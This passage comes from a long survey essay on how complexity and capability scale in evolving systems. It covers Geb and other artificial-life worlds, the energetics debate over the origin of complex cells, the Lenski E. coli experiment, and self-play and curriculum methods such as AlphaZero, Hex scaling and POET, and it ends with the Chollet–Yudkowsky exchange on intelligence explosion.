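|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 10.2 |
| 20 | 400 | 40 | 16,000 | 12.0 |
| 40 | 1,600 | 80 | 128,000 | 13.9 |
| 80 | 6,400 | 160 | about 1 million | 15.8 |
| 80 million | 6.4 quadrillion | 160 million | about 10²⁴ | 53 |

Each doubling of both limits adds 1.87 genes, whatever the starting point, and multiplies the number of neurons by eight. Each extra gene therefore requires about three times as many neurons. From the smallest world Channon ran to the largest, the number of neurons increases 512-fold and complexity rises by 55 percent. Doubling the complexity of the largest runs would require raising both limits about 350-fold and using roughly 42 million times as many neurons.

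If the number of neurons a laboratory can simulate doubles every year, both limits can double every three years, and complexity rises by 1.87 genes each time. Exponential growth in resources therefore produces only linear growth in complexity, and the percentage gain shrinks, from 18 percent for the first doubling in the table to 13 percent for the third. If resources grew only linearly, each new gene would take longer to appear than the last.

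Channon compares the 53 genes of his thought experiment with the roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes of a nematode worm, a mouse or a human. The two kinds of gene are not equivalent, because a gene in Geb is a rule for growing a small network. But for Geb to reach 20,000 of its own genes on this line, both limits would have to rise by a factor with more than 3,200 digits.

He adds that this need not conflict with the history of life, because Earth has around 5 × 10³⁰ bacteria and other cells without a nucleus, far more than even his imaginary world has. But with a population that large and a neuron cap to match, the fitted line gives only about 99 genes, which weakens this defence. Life's complexity might still grow logarithmically with scale, but the slope would have to be far steeper than Geb's.

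The extrapolation is uncertain because the data cover only an eightfold range in each limit. A power law through the two ends of the fitted line, with complexity rising as the 0.21 power of scale, would differ from that line by less than 0.3 of a gene at the sizes Channon ran. But at a million times the largest scale, it would give about 290 genes instead of 53. The experiment supports steeply diminishing returns more firmly than it supports an exact logarithm.

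### Is Geb limited only by time and memory?

Channon concluded that complexity in Geb, like complexity in nature, has only physical limits, which for Geb are time and computer memory. No computer or planet can hold unlimited complexity, so he was applying Ackley's standard of indefinite scalability, under which raising the physical limits must keep raising the maximum complexity. Channon recommends stating how far such a test was scaled, and the Geb test reached a world length of 80 and 160 neurons per agent.

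In the same paper, he wrote that complexity comparable to nature's, within a feasible time, would "almost certainly" require a better scaling law. The two statements are compatible because the first is about whether there is a fixed ceiling and the second is about the resources needed to raise it. Resources do hold Geb back, since raising both limits helps without any other change. But the gains are so small that a rule change that improved the scaling law would soon help more than any plausible increase in hardware.

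*Practical Steps Toward Indefinite Scalability* (2020) draws a more hopeful conclusion, citing Channon's experiment as evidence that available computing power is at least part of what limits artificial life. It proposes building worlds that make better use of existing parallel hardware, because a very large increase in scale might make qualitatively different things possible. That could happen, but Geb's smooth curve shows no sign of it within the range tested.

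*On the potential for open-endedness in neural networks* (Guttenberg, Virgo and Penn, 2018) offers a general account of why complexity saturates. Some pressures favour greater complexity and others oppose it, and the outcome depends on how each changes as complexity grows. If the benefit of an extra part shrinks while its drawbacks stay the same, growth eventually stops, however strong the benefit was at first. Harmful mutations are one such drawback, because a longer set of working instructions has more places where an error can do damage. In an earlier predator-prey model by Guttenberg and Nigel Goldenfeld, the level at which complexity saturated depended on both the size of the system and the mutation rate, so more space alone would not have kept complexity growing there either.

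It is unclear which pressure flattens Geb's curve. Each further gene may bring less benefit, but Channon could not interpret the evolved agents' behaviour well enough to check. Rising mutation damage is not an obvious candidate, because Geb flips one bit per child regardless of genome length.

### Attempts to find a better scaling law

*An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019) treats indefinitely scalable complexity as a hallmark of open-ended systems and describes improving on Geb's logarithmic scaling as an open question. Five years later, Channon called it a "grand challenge". Geb was then still the only system anyone had tested in this way.

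Later work has scaled up other worlds, but has not produced faster than logarithmic growth on a comparable measure. *JaxLife* (Lu, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) examined how a world of evolving agents and programmable robots changes with the number of agents. Its indicators, including energy use, changes to the terrain and sensitivity to messages, are signs of complex behaviour rather than counts of working parts. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) reports 40 trials at each of six sizes and seven durations. Larger and longer-running worlds had more activity and larger compressed video files, a rough proxy for complexity, but both measures were generally lower per cell and per time step.

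The most dramatic growth occurs in Horiguchi and Sayama's *Hash Chemistry* (2026). Its organisms are connected patterns of coloured cells, and a fixed but arbitrary formula gives every possible pattern a score. The program picks two occupied cells at random, compares the patterns they belong to, and copies the higher-scoring one over the other. In a large enough space, the population can shift suddenly from compact patterns to runaway growth. But Horiguchi and Sayama measure complexity as size, and Tierra's long, padded programs showed that growth in size may mean little. They also trace part of the runaway growth to the program being more likely to pick patterns with more cells.

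Channon thinks the most promising route is a world that can produce its own major transitions, in which organisms that once reproduced independently become parts of a larger organism, as single cells did in animals and plants. He doubts that a simulation starting from something as simple as the early universe could produce these transitions unaided, so he thinks its designer would have to build in some of the steps that nature took.

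## Life on Earth and the dispute over energy and complex cells

The origin of complex cells is an example of the kind of transition Channon hopes to see in a simulated world. Bacteria and archaea, together known as prokaryotes, are mostly tiny cells without a nucleus. Animals, plants, fungi and many single-celled organisms are eukaryotes. Their larger cells contain a nucleus, internal membranes, and mitochondria, which make most of the cell's ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell. Mitochondria descend from free-living bacteria that came to live inside another prokaryote. All known eukaryotes share one ancestor, so complex cells seem to have arisen only once in about four billion years.

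Life on Earth is the only lineage known to have become very complex, and biologists disagree about whether a shortage of energy kept it simple for so long. In this debate, they mostly measure complexity by the number of different genes a cell has and uses, which is a count of types of parts.

### Energy per gene

Lane and Martin (2010), in *The energetics of genome complexity*, argued that energy was the obstacle to complex cells. A growing microbe uses about 2 percent of its energy to copy DNA and about 75 percent to make proteins, so extra genes need energy mainly for making the proteins they encode. The gut bacterium *E. coli* has about 4,400 genes. With ten times as many, it would need nearly ten times the energy, or it would have to make less of the proteins it already depends on.

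Lane and Martin then divided each cell's power by its number of genes. The table follows their calculation, giving power per cell in picowatts (trillionths of a watt) and power per gene in femtowatts (thousandths of a picowatt).

| Cell | Power per cell | Different genes | Power per gene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average bacterium | 0.49 pW | 5,000 | 0.1 fW |
| The same bacterium with more genes | 0.49 pW | 20,000 | 0.025 fW |
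| That bacterium enlarged to the size of a protozoan | about 1,200 pW | 20,000, in 125,000 copies | 0.0005 fW |
| Average protozoan (a single-celled eukaryote) | 2,286 pW | 20,000 | about 115 fW |

The third row shows why, on this account, a bacterium cannot simply grow larger. Bacteria make ATP at their outer membrane. If the cell's radius increases 50-fold, its surface grows 2,500-fold but its volume grows 125,000-fold, so each unit of volume gets a fiftieth of the energy. The enlarged bacterium has about 230,000 times less power per gene than the protozoan, the source of the paper's much-quoted figure of 200,000.

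Most of that factor comes from dividing the enlarged bacterium's power among many copies of its genome. The bacterium would produce about half as much power as the protozoan, so with a single copy of its 20,000 genes it would have about 61 femtowatts per gene, also about half the protozoan's figure. The argument therefore depends on showing why a large bacterium can't manage with one copy of its genome.

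Lane and Martin's reason is that making ATP this way is dangerous. The membrane holds a voltage of 150 to 200 millivolts across about five nanometres, an electric field comparable to that of a lightning bolt. They argue that the cell must keep some respiratory genes near the membrane to adjust the machinery quickly when the voltage changes. Giant bacteria do carry many genomes near their membranes. *Epulopiscium fishelsoni*, which can grow to 0.6 millimetres long, has up to 600,000 copies. But each copy is a complete genome, including thousands of genes unrelated to respiration.

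Mitochondria removed most of this burden. Over time they lost most of their genes or passed them to the host's chromosomes, keeping only a small set needed on site. In Lane and Martin's comparison, 200,000 copies of *Epulopiscium*'s genome contain 760 billion base pairs, while the same number of average mitochondrial genomes contain 6 billion. The host then had enough energy to maintain a much larger genome in its nucleus. Lane and Martin add that oxygen can't explain the difference, because switching to it raises the ATP supply tenfold at most and many bacteria already use it.

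The 200,000-fold figure describes capacity, and eukaryotes have used little of it. Lane's follow-up, *Energetics and genetics across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide* (2011), notes that eukaryotes have on average around 500 times as much DNA as prokaryotes but only four times as many genes. Lane and Martin wrote that mitochondria gave cells "the chance—but not the necessity—of becoming complex". They argue that energy limits prokaryotes, but they do not claim that an energy surplus produces complexity by itself. They also named findings that would refute their account, such as a eukaryote whose ancestors never had mitochondria, or a giant bacterium that respires quickly without thousands of genomes.

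### What a gene costs the cell

In *The bioenergetic costs of a gene* (2015), Lynch and Marinov reject the idea that cells needed mitochondria before they could add substantial numbers of genes. They measure the energy a gene requires as a fraction of all the energy the cell uses in its lifetime. On this measure, a large cell with many genome copies is at no special disadvantage, because making the same amount of protein from more copies of a gene does not increase the energy needed to make that protein.

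They then looked for the jump in energy that mitochondria should have produced. Lynch and Marinov (2017), in *Membranes, energetics, and evolution across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide*, report that the cost of building a cell of volume V, in cubic micrometres, is about

27 × V^0.97 billion ATP

across cells whose volumes span four orders of magnitude. A cell a thousand times larger costs about 800 times as much to build. Bacteria and eukaryotes lie on the same line, with no break where mitochondria appear. *Revisiting the hypothesis of an energetic barrier to genome complexity* (Chiyomaru and Takemoto, 2020) returned to the data behind the original claim, which came from only 55 prokaryotes and 12 eukaryotes, and presented similar results on scaling.

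Membrane area did not look scarce either. In *E. coli*, the molecular machines that make ATP cover about 1.8 percent of the cell's surface. The outer surface of all the mitochondria in a eukaryotic cell is usually about as large as the cell's own surface, and never more than five times as large in the species measured. Folding inside mitochondria increases the area only by a factor of about 2.4 to 5.2. Lynch and Marinov also estimate that making the fats in mitochondrial membranes takes about 15 percent of the energy needed to build a small eukaryotic cell, energy that bacteria do not have to spend.

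The ATP estimates are still in dispute. *ATP requirements for growth reveal the bioenergetic impact of mitochondrial symbiosis* objects that Lynch and Marinov count 23.5 ATP for every amino acid in a protein, even when the cell takes the amino acid from food, and estimates that the actual biosynthetic requirement for *E. coli* is at least 84 times lower. Martin (2026), in *Demand-only energetics at 120 ATP per glucose*, calculates that Lynch's figures would require the bacterium to extract about 120 ATP from each glucose molecule, which is thermodynamically impossible. Part of the discrepancy may come from definitions, because Lynch and Marinov also count the ATP a cell forgoes when it turns food into building material. If the estimates are too high by a similar factor for bacteria and eukaryotes, correcting them would still leave both groups on one continuous line. Martin's side thinks the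 error discredits the whole case against the mitochondrial explanation.

### Small populations and accumulation by chance

If energy was not the obstacle, something else must explain why eukaryotic genomes grew so large. Lynch and Marinov favour weak selection as the explanation. Extra DNA uses a little energy and adds another place where harmful mutations can occur, so selection tends to remove it. But selection can only act on a disadvantage large enough to outweigh the effects of chance.

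The threshold depends on the effective population size, Nₑ, which is the size of an idealised population in which chance would matter as much as it does in the real one. For selection to outweigh chance, a net advantage or disadvantage has to exceed roughly 1/Nₑ in a species with one set of chromosomes, or 1/(2Nₑ) in a species with two. If an extra stretch of DNA reduces fitness by one part in a million, selection removes it from a bacterial species with an effective population of 100 million, where the threshold is one part in 100 million. The same DNA can spread by chance in a species with two sets of chromosomes and an effective population of 100,000, because the threshold there is five parts in a million.

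Population size therefore has the opposite effect here from the one it has in Geb, since a large population keeps genomes small. But much of what accumulates by chance in small populations may do nothing, like the padding in Tierra's long programs, though some of it can later acquire a function.

Lane and Martin had already asked why prokaryotes with small populations do not tend to become eukaryotic. This is a good question because weak selection explains what a lineage can tolerate better than it explains why one lineage evolved a nucleus. The energy and population-size explanations are compatible, since a cell might need both spare energy to run new genes and weak enough selection to keep them until they become useful.

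### When the energy constraint begins to bind

Schavemaker and Muñoz-Gómez (2022) tried to determine how much mitochondria benefit cells by comparing cells of the same volume and genome size. They agreed with Lynch and Marinov that energy per gene is the wrong measure, but thought Lynch and Marinov had overlooked the energy needed to copy so many bacterial genomes.

Their model first estimates how large a cell can grow before its outer membrane can no longer supply enough energy. This limit depends heavily on the cell's shape, how quickly it divides, and how much of its membrane it uses for respiration. A spherical bacterium that divides every hour and devotes 8 percent of its membrane to respiration reaches the limit at about 1 cubic micrometre, roughly the size of *E. coli*. If it takes ten hours to divide, the limit rises to about 500 cubic micrometres. Slow division combined with a flatter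 shape and more respiratory membrane raises it above 100,000.

The energy needed to copy DNA sets a different limit on genome size. Copying one base pair takes about 101 ATP, and the model assumes a bacterium has one genome per cubic micrometre of cell, a volume that takes about 27 billion ATP to build. Copying about 270 million base pairs would use all of that energy. If a bacterium can spare 10 percent, it can copy nearly 30 million base pairs, enough for 20,000 genes and a good deal of regulatory sequence. The largest known prokaryotic genomes have about 16 million base pairs. Copying them would take around 6 percent of the energy in this model, which might matter in competition but is far below the physical limit.

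For genomes of one to ten million base pairs, the eukaryotic arrangement saves less than 10 percent of the energy budget. The advantage grows with genome size but never exceeds threefold up to 100 million base pairs, whereas Lane and Martin calculated a 200,000-fold difference. There may have been no advantage at first, before the captured bacteria had lost most of their genes.

The last common ancestor of living eukaryotes probably had a genome of 20 to 50 million base pairs and a volume of 23 to 57 cubic micrometres. Both figures are within or close to the range where large prokaryotes and small eukaryotes overlap. Schavemaker and Muñoz-Gómez conclude that the first eukaryotes may not have needed mitochondria, but that their larger and faster-dividing descendants did. The 2025 review *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* takes the same position and considers the nucleus at least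 as important as mitochondria to the initial transition.

This is the most convincing resolution so far, although it comes from a model and not from a surviving cell that made the transition without mitochondria. It also means that what limited complexity changed over time, because extra energy would have done little for a small cell with a small genome and became valuable only after other innovations had made large cells workable. One of those innovations may have been the internal skeleton that carries material around the cell, since a large cell cannot rely on molecules drifting to where they are needed.

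### A limit on the search for proteins

Another proposal is that evolution in prokaryotes exhausted one way of finding new designs. Muro, Ballesteros and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition*, compared the average length of genes and proteins in 6,519 species. Three DNA base pairs specify one amino acid, so in bacteria and archaea protein length increases in proportion to gene length. This holds until average gene length reaches about 1,500 base pairs. In species with longer genes, proteins still average about 500 amino acids, and nearly all the extra length is noncoding, meaning it is not translated into protein.

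Muro and colleagues interpret the plateau as a search problem. There are 20 standard amino acids, so each one added to a protein multiplies the number of possible sequences by 20, and at a length of 500 there are about 10⁶⁵⁰. They argue that finding longer useful proteins became infeasible, and that eukaryotes escaped this dead end because evolution could search through noncoding sequences instead. Noncoding sequences let a cell assemble the pieces of one gene in several ways and control when each version appears.

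The plateau in protein length is striking and rests on a large dataset, but the evidence that it reflects the difficulty of finding longer proteins is weaker. Muro and colleagues measure this difficulty as the time since life's last universal common ancestor divided by gene length, and they find that it peaks near 1,500 base pairs. If gene length grows exponentially, as in their model, this ratio always peaks at about 2.72 times the starting length. They estimate a starting length of 554 base pairs, which puts the peak at 1,506. The match with the plateau is suggestive, but any exponential process would produce such a peak, whether or not longer proteins were hard to find. Protein length could also have stopped growing because long proteins take a lot of resources to make and are slow to fold.

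Muro and colleagues point out that the noncoding phase became possible only after many mitochondrial genes had moved into the nucleus. They call for research on how energy and information interact, and they do not present search as a rival explanation to energy.

### Twelve populations in an unchanging flask

Nobody can rerun the origin of eukaryotes, but bacteria reproduce quickly enough for researchers to test directly how they evolve in a simple, constant environment. In 1988 Richard Lenski, who later worked on the Avida study of EQU, started twelve populations of *E. coli* from nearly identical ancestors. Each population lives in a flask with a small amount of glucose. Every day the researchers transfer one percent of the culture to a fresh flask, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold over between six and seven generations. The team regularly freezes samples so it can later revive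 ancestors and grow them in competition with their descendants.

Fitness here means growth relative to the ancestor in such a competition. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013), in *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations*, found that over 50,000 generations it followed a power law:

fitness = (1 + bt)^a

where t is the number of generations and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The curve has no upper limit, but it flattens quickly. Since a is only about 0.1, doubling the number of generations eventually multiplies fitness by about 1.07. The average population was about 1.7 times as fit as the ancestor after 50,000 generations, and the formula gives about 4.7 after 2.5 billion.

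The bacteria kept improving without accumulating DNA. *Tempo and mode of genome evolution in a 50,000-generation experiment* (Tenaillon and colleagues, 2016) reports that the average genome lost about 63,000 base pairs, or 1.4 percent. A shorter genome can still store more information about its environment, so this does not prove that complexity fell. But a steady supply of glucose over many generations did not cause genomes to expand. The environment was also not perfectly constant, because some populations split into types that lived partly on each other's waste.

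After about 31,500 generations, one of the twelve *E. coli* populations evolved the ability to use a much larger food source, citrate, and its numbers increased several-fold. The growth medium had always contained about twelve molecules of citrate for every molecule of glucose, but *E. coli* normally cannot take up citrate when oxygen is present. The bacteria already had a gene for a suitable transporter, but it is normally active only without oxygen. A duplication placed a copy of the gene next to a DNA switch that is active when oxygen is present.

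Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, restarted evolution from frozen samples of this population. The ability to use citrate evolved again only in bacteria descended from samples taken at generation 20,000 or later, which suggests that earlier mutations had made it more likely. None of the other eleven populations had acquired it after more than 60,000 generations. Yet Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, obtained citrate-using *E. coli* within weeks by selecting for the ability directly. The main experiment favoured fast growth on glucose and moved the bacteria on after a day, so a weak initial ability to use citrate gave little advantage. The energy in citrate was available from the first day, but the bacteria lacked a workable series of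 steps towards using it.

### Human culture and the growth of its own resources

The citrate users enlarged their resource base once, but human societies have done so repeatedly, for example by learning to burn coal. Their technology is a self-modifying system in the sense that each generation inherits skills and tools and alters them. Winters and Charbonneau (2025), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution*, simulated how such growth might start.

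In their model, a society has two strings of zeros and ones. One represents its technology and the other its needs, problems and goals, which they call the search space. The length of each string stands for its complexity. The more closely the strings match, the more effective the technology is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each generation, the society produces

R = (length of search space × effectiveness) − (length of technology × (1 − effectiveness))

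If both strings are 20 digits long and effectiveness is 0.8, the society produces 16 − 4 = 12 units. At 0.4 it produces 8 − 12 = −4. When the strings have equal length, output is positive only if the technology is more than half effective. R also sets how many changes the society can try. Each change removes, flips or adds a digit in one of the strings. Every society starts with strings of two digits and a reserve of 100 units, and collapses if it uses up the reserve.

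About 98 percent of the runs collapsed. In the few that didn't, complexity crossed a threshold, then kept rising and in some runs accelerated. A society with a short search space produces few resources, so it tries few changes and rarely discovers a useful addition. A longer search space can produce more resources, which allow more attempts and make further additions more likely. At the start, a society has enough resources for at most two attempts per generation, while a perfectly effective one with 1,000 digits has enough for 1,000.

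This takeoff required rising resource production, selection strong enough to keep useful additions, and enough random change to stop technology and goals from settling into a perfect fit. When societies adopted changes almost at random, every run collapsed, because extra attempts do not help a society that cannot tell good changes from bad ones. Societies survived longest on average when selection was almost perfect, but most remained stuck with technology only about 11 digits long. The share of runs that survived to the end of the simulation was highest, at 11.4 percent, when selection was strong on technology and somewhat weaker on goals.

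The runaway growth depends partly on the assumption that each extra digit in the search space adds one unit to the resources a society could obtain, however many it already has, so nothing in the model becomes scarcer or harder to extract. Winters and Charbonneau acknowledge this and suggest giving different problems different yields, which might produce long periods of stagnation. Their reserve of 100 units represents stocks such as the large animals of the Pleistocene ice ages, which were plentiful until people overexploited them. A society living on such a stock has to find a sustainable way to use it, or a new technology, before it runs out.

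## Self-play in games and generated worlds

Winters and Charbonneau's simulated societies began to grow rapidly only when their problems and goals grew along with their technology. A program that learns a game by playing against itself gets growing challenges automatically, because every improvement also improves its opponent. The studies below mostly show growth in capability, measured as playing strength or the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, and did not count working parts inside the networks.

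### AlphaZero

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone.

AlphaZero starts with a neural network whose weights are random. For any position, the network outputs a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move, the program searches ahead by simulating many continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that it has not yet explored much. The share of the search that goes to each move gives a second set of probabilities, π. These are usually better than the network's own, because they draw on looking ahead. The program chooses its moves from π until the game ends, and the rules determine the result z. Training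 then adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's, and the third keeps the weights θ small. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 20 percent but 70 percent of the search goes into that move. Training raises the network's probability towards 70 percent. The next search uses this better network, so it produces better moves to train on.

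The latest network plays both sides, so the opponent is always as strong as the player. A beginner who played only grandmasters would lose every game and learn little about which moves were less bad. The rules also serve as a perfect evaluator, since they determine the result of every game with almost no computation and the program cannot get credit for a game it hasn't won.

AlphaZero's training used a lot of compute. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate games and only 64, of a newer type, to train the network on them. AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, the shogi program Elmo after less than two, and AlphaGo Lee, an earlier Go program, after eight. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games and drew the rest, although it examined only 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million.

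*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) reports that since AlphaZero appeared in 2017, training methods that include self-play have reached or passed human level in StarCraft II, Stratego, Dota 2 and Diplomacy. But AlphaZero was general only in its learning procedure. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi or chess cannot play Go well.

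### How the board sets the ceiling in Hex

AlphaZero's results don't show how much of its improvement depended on compute and how much depended on the game itself. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, separated the two by varying compute and board size independently in the game of Hex. Two players take turns placing tokens on a rhombus-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. The rules are the same at any board size, so a researcher can make the game harder without changing anything else.

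Jones trained about 200 networks of varying depth, width and length of training on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He saved 2,800 snapshots of them and played these against each other in about 700 million games. He then calculated Elo ratings, in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. An existing program can play Hex perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so Jones gave perfect play a rating of zero, and every weaker player had a negative rating.

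On every board, the best rating achievable with a given amount of compute stayed flat at first, because very small amounts of training gave no improvement over random play. It then rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in compute until it levelled off at perfect play. The compute needed to reach perfect play rose sevenfold with each step in board size. On Jones's fitted line, it was roughly 10¹¹ arithmetic operations for the 3×3 board and 10¹⁶ for the 9×9 board.

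This is an unusually clear case of the limit on improvement shifting from compute to the game and back. A network given a tenth of the compute needed for perfect play is about 500 points short, and ten times as much compute closes the gap. Another tenfold increase adds nothing, because no better way to play exists. If the board then grows by one row and one column, perfect play takes seven times as much compute, so extra compute becomes useful again.

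Even below the ceiling, compute brought diminishing returns. A player with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time, anywhere on the slope. Jones noticed that the odds are the same in a much simpler contest, where each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute and the highest number wins. This might mean that training amounts to sampling strategies and keeping the best, but Jones regarded the match as a coincidence pending tests in other games. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) later found similar scaling with compute in Connect Four and Pentago, though that does not settle whether training works like sampling.

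A game with only a few lines of rules can take an enormous amount of compute to master. If the sevenfold rule continued up to a 19×19 board, which Jones did not test, perfect play would take about 280 million times as much compute as on the 9×9. But everything the network learned would still be about Hex. Hannun (2021) argues more generally in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* that self-play usually reaches a fixed point if the source of data and the range of possible models stay the same.

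### POET and its obstacle courses

In self-play, an agent faces changing opponents in a fixed game. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) argued in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* that no amount of competition at a fixed task such as Go would produce an AI that could write poetry or invent mathematics. Their program, POET, therefore changes the task as well.

POET evolves obstacle courses together with two-legged simulated walkers that try to cross them. It starts with flat ground and an untrained walker, and then repeats three operations:

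1. It makes altered copies of courses whose walkers already do well, for example with wider gaps or higher stumps. It keeps a copy only if the walker's initial score on it is between 50 and 300, which excludes courses that are hopeless or trivial, and it prefers courses unlike those it has already produced.
2. It trains each walker on its own course.
3. It tests walkers on each other's courses, and if a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

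POET can generate new courses from each solved one, so it meets Soros and Stanley's condition that new individuals must create opportunities for others.

Wang and colleagues then took hard courses that POET had produced and solved, and trained new walkers on them directly with the same learning algorithm. A walker needed 230 points to pass. The best of five attempts scored 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps. The walkers had learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle, because they lost 100 points for falling and much less for standing still.

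In a second comparison, the new walkers began on flat ground, and each time they did well the course became slightly more like the target. This often worked for the easiest targets but failed on the harder ones, even though each attempt could use as many training steps as POET had spent on the line of courses leading to that target. POET's successful walkers had often reached their targets indirectly, by learning a skill on one course that turned out to help on another.

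The comparison favours POET in two ways. Wang and colleagues chose the targets from courses that POET had solved, which excluded any that only direct training could solve. The budget also left out POET's training on its other courses, even though useful walkers transferred from them to the targets. But that training also produced walkers for those other courses, so not all of it should count as training for the targets.

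*Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017) describes an earlier experiment that supports the same conclusion. When simulated two-legged robots were bred only for moving differently from all previous robots, they ended up walking better, on average, than robots bred for walking. As in Avida, rewarding only the final goal can discard the steps that lead to it.

### Counting new challenges

*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) counted the new courses that POET both created and eventually solved, to find out how long it could keep going. A course counted only if it was neither too easy nor too hard for every walker the run had produced so far. These requirements exclude trivial variations and courses that no walker could ever cross.

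The original POET's count stopped rising after about 20,000 rounds. It described each course by a handful of numbers, such as the height of the stumps and the width of the gaps, and it had run out of new combinations that mattered. The enhanced version generated the ground with a small neural network that could grow, so it could produce landscapes of almost any shape. Its count was still rising at 60,000 rounds, when the runs ended after about 12 days on 750 processor cores.

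The enhanced version also had a new way of judging whether a course was novel and a stricter rule for replacing walkers. Wang and colleagues tested each change separately with the old course descriptions. Neither change affected the range of courses, but the first took 82 percent more computation and the second took 20 percent less. The richer descriptions were therefore probably what kept the count rising.

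Enhanced POET slowed slightly after 30,000 rounds because harder courses took longer to learn. More compute would have helped at that point, whereas it would only have made the original POET stop sooner. Wang and colleagues expected Enhanced POET to stop eventually too, because a walker can physically cross only a limited range of obstacles.

AdA, a much larger system introduced in 2023, ran into limits similar to Geb's two limits on complexity. It trained in a 3D world with 25 billion possible tasks, and a program kept selecting the ones from which the agent could learn most. Hughes and colleagues report that new abilities began to level off after about a month. Making the agent larger and adding more tasks each widened the range of worlds it could handle.

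### Worlds written by language models

Since then, researchers have begun to use language models to invent the tasks. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) does this in Craftax, a game in which an agent gathers resources, advances through dungeon floors and fights increasingly dangerous enemies. A language model receives a report on what the agent can and cannot yet do, describes a suitable practice level, and writes the code for it. The code can change the map, the agent's starting equipment and the rules of combat.

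The system favors levels that the agent sometimes solves. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the level's value for learning is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for a level the agent solves half the time, about 0.05 for one it solves 95 percent of the time, and zero for one it never solves. The agent also gets a large bonus for reaching each level's goal. Without the bonus, agents collected the game's easy rewards for things like eating and ignored the skill the level was meant to teach. The language model then could not distinguish levels that were too hard from levels the agent had not tried.

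Agents trained this way scored 17 percent higher on average than those trained with the best earlier method. They also won some late-game fights that agents trained with earlier methods never won. Language models that reasoned better designed better sequences of levels, so here a better source of challenges raised the agents' performance. The language model also brought in information from outside the game, because it had already learned from human text.

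*A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026) shows how much the intermediate steps can matter. Agents trained directly on the hardest environment never learned to solve it. All but one of the agents that first trained on a generated sequence of easier environments solved it every time. The exception, whose sequence contained only the two hardest environments, never solved it.

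Mitsides and colleagues' system still runs every level on a fixed game engine and targets Craftax, so human design limits how complex its worlds can become. Learned worlds could loosen that limit, because a neural network generates them instead of an engine. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced a model that generates interactive worlds in real time, with sound, physics and human motion. Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) introduced an agent, built on Gemini models, that plays, reasons and learns in 3D virtual worlds. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses language models to simulate worlds in text for general-purpose agents. Language models can also set themselves reasoning problems, which need no simulated world.

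Learned worlds are less reliable evaluators than game rules. Mitsides and colleagues kept the engine so that the physics would always be valid. If a generated world's physics is wrong, an agent can become very good at something that works only there.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky on the limits of surroundings

François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described is impossible because an agent's environment limits its intelligence. Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes much of the essay and answers it point by point.

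Chollet's first premise is that general intelligence does not exist. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems, and he points out that an octopus is good at being an octopus and a human at being human. Yudkowsky replies that most of those possible problems have no pattern in them, whereas the real world is full of patterns. His example is a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule puts the chance of another head at

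(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule estimates the chance of heads at about two-thirds. It works for a coin with any steady bias, so it is more general than a rule that always predicts 73 percent. A human who can also spot alternating patterns is more general still. AlphaZero also shows degrees of generality, because its learning procedure handled several games but each trained network handled only one.

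Chollet also holds that a mind, its body and its environment have to develop together. Children who grow up without human culture do not develop normal human intelligence, and he thinks improving the brain alone would do little, like speeding up one conveyor belt in a factory. Yudkowsky accepts that a mind needs some experience but doubts that it needs a lot. People took a long time to build up their knowledge of Go, and AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, surpassed it in three days without seeing a human game. POET's walkers needed courses that developed alongside them, as Chollet would expect, but a program produced those courses in about ten days, which fits Yudkowsky's view.

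The third premise is that the environment is already the bottleneck. Chollet argues that people with exceptionally high IQs do not achieve proportionally exceptional things, and that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky answers that human brains are all very similar, so differences between people are weak evidence about a mind that is far larger or faster. He guesses that AI research would progress perhaps 50 times faster if the researchers thought a thousand times faster, but at most five times faster if their computers were a thousand times faster. If the gain per doubling is constant, doubling the speed of thought would speed up research by about 48 percent, and doubling the speed of computers would speed it up by at most about 18 percent. Game-playing experiments cannot test these figures, since none of the programs did research.

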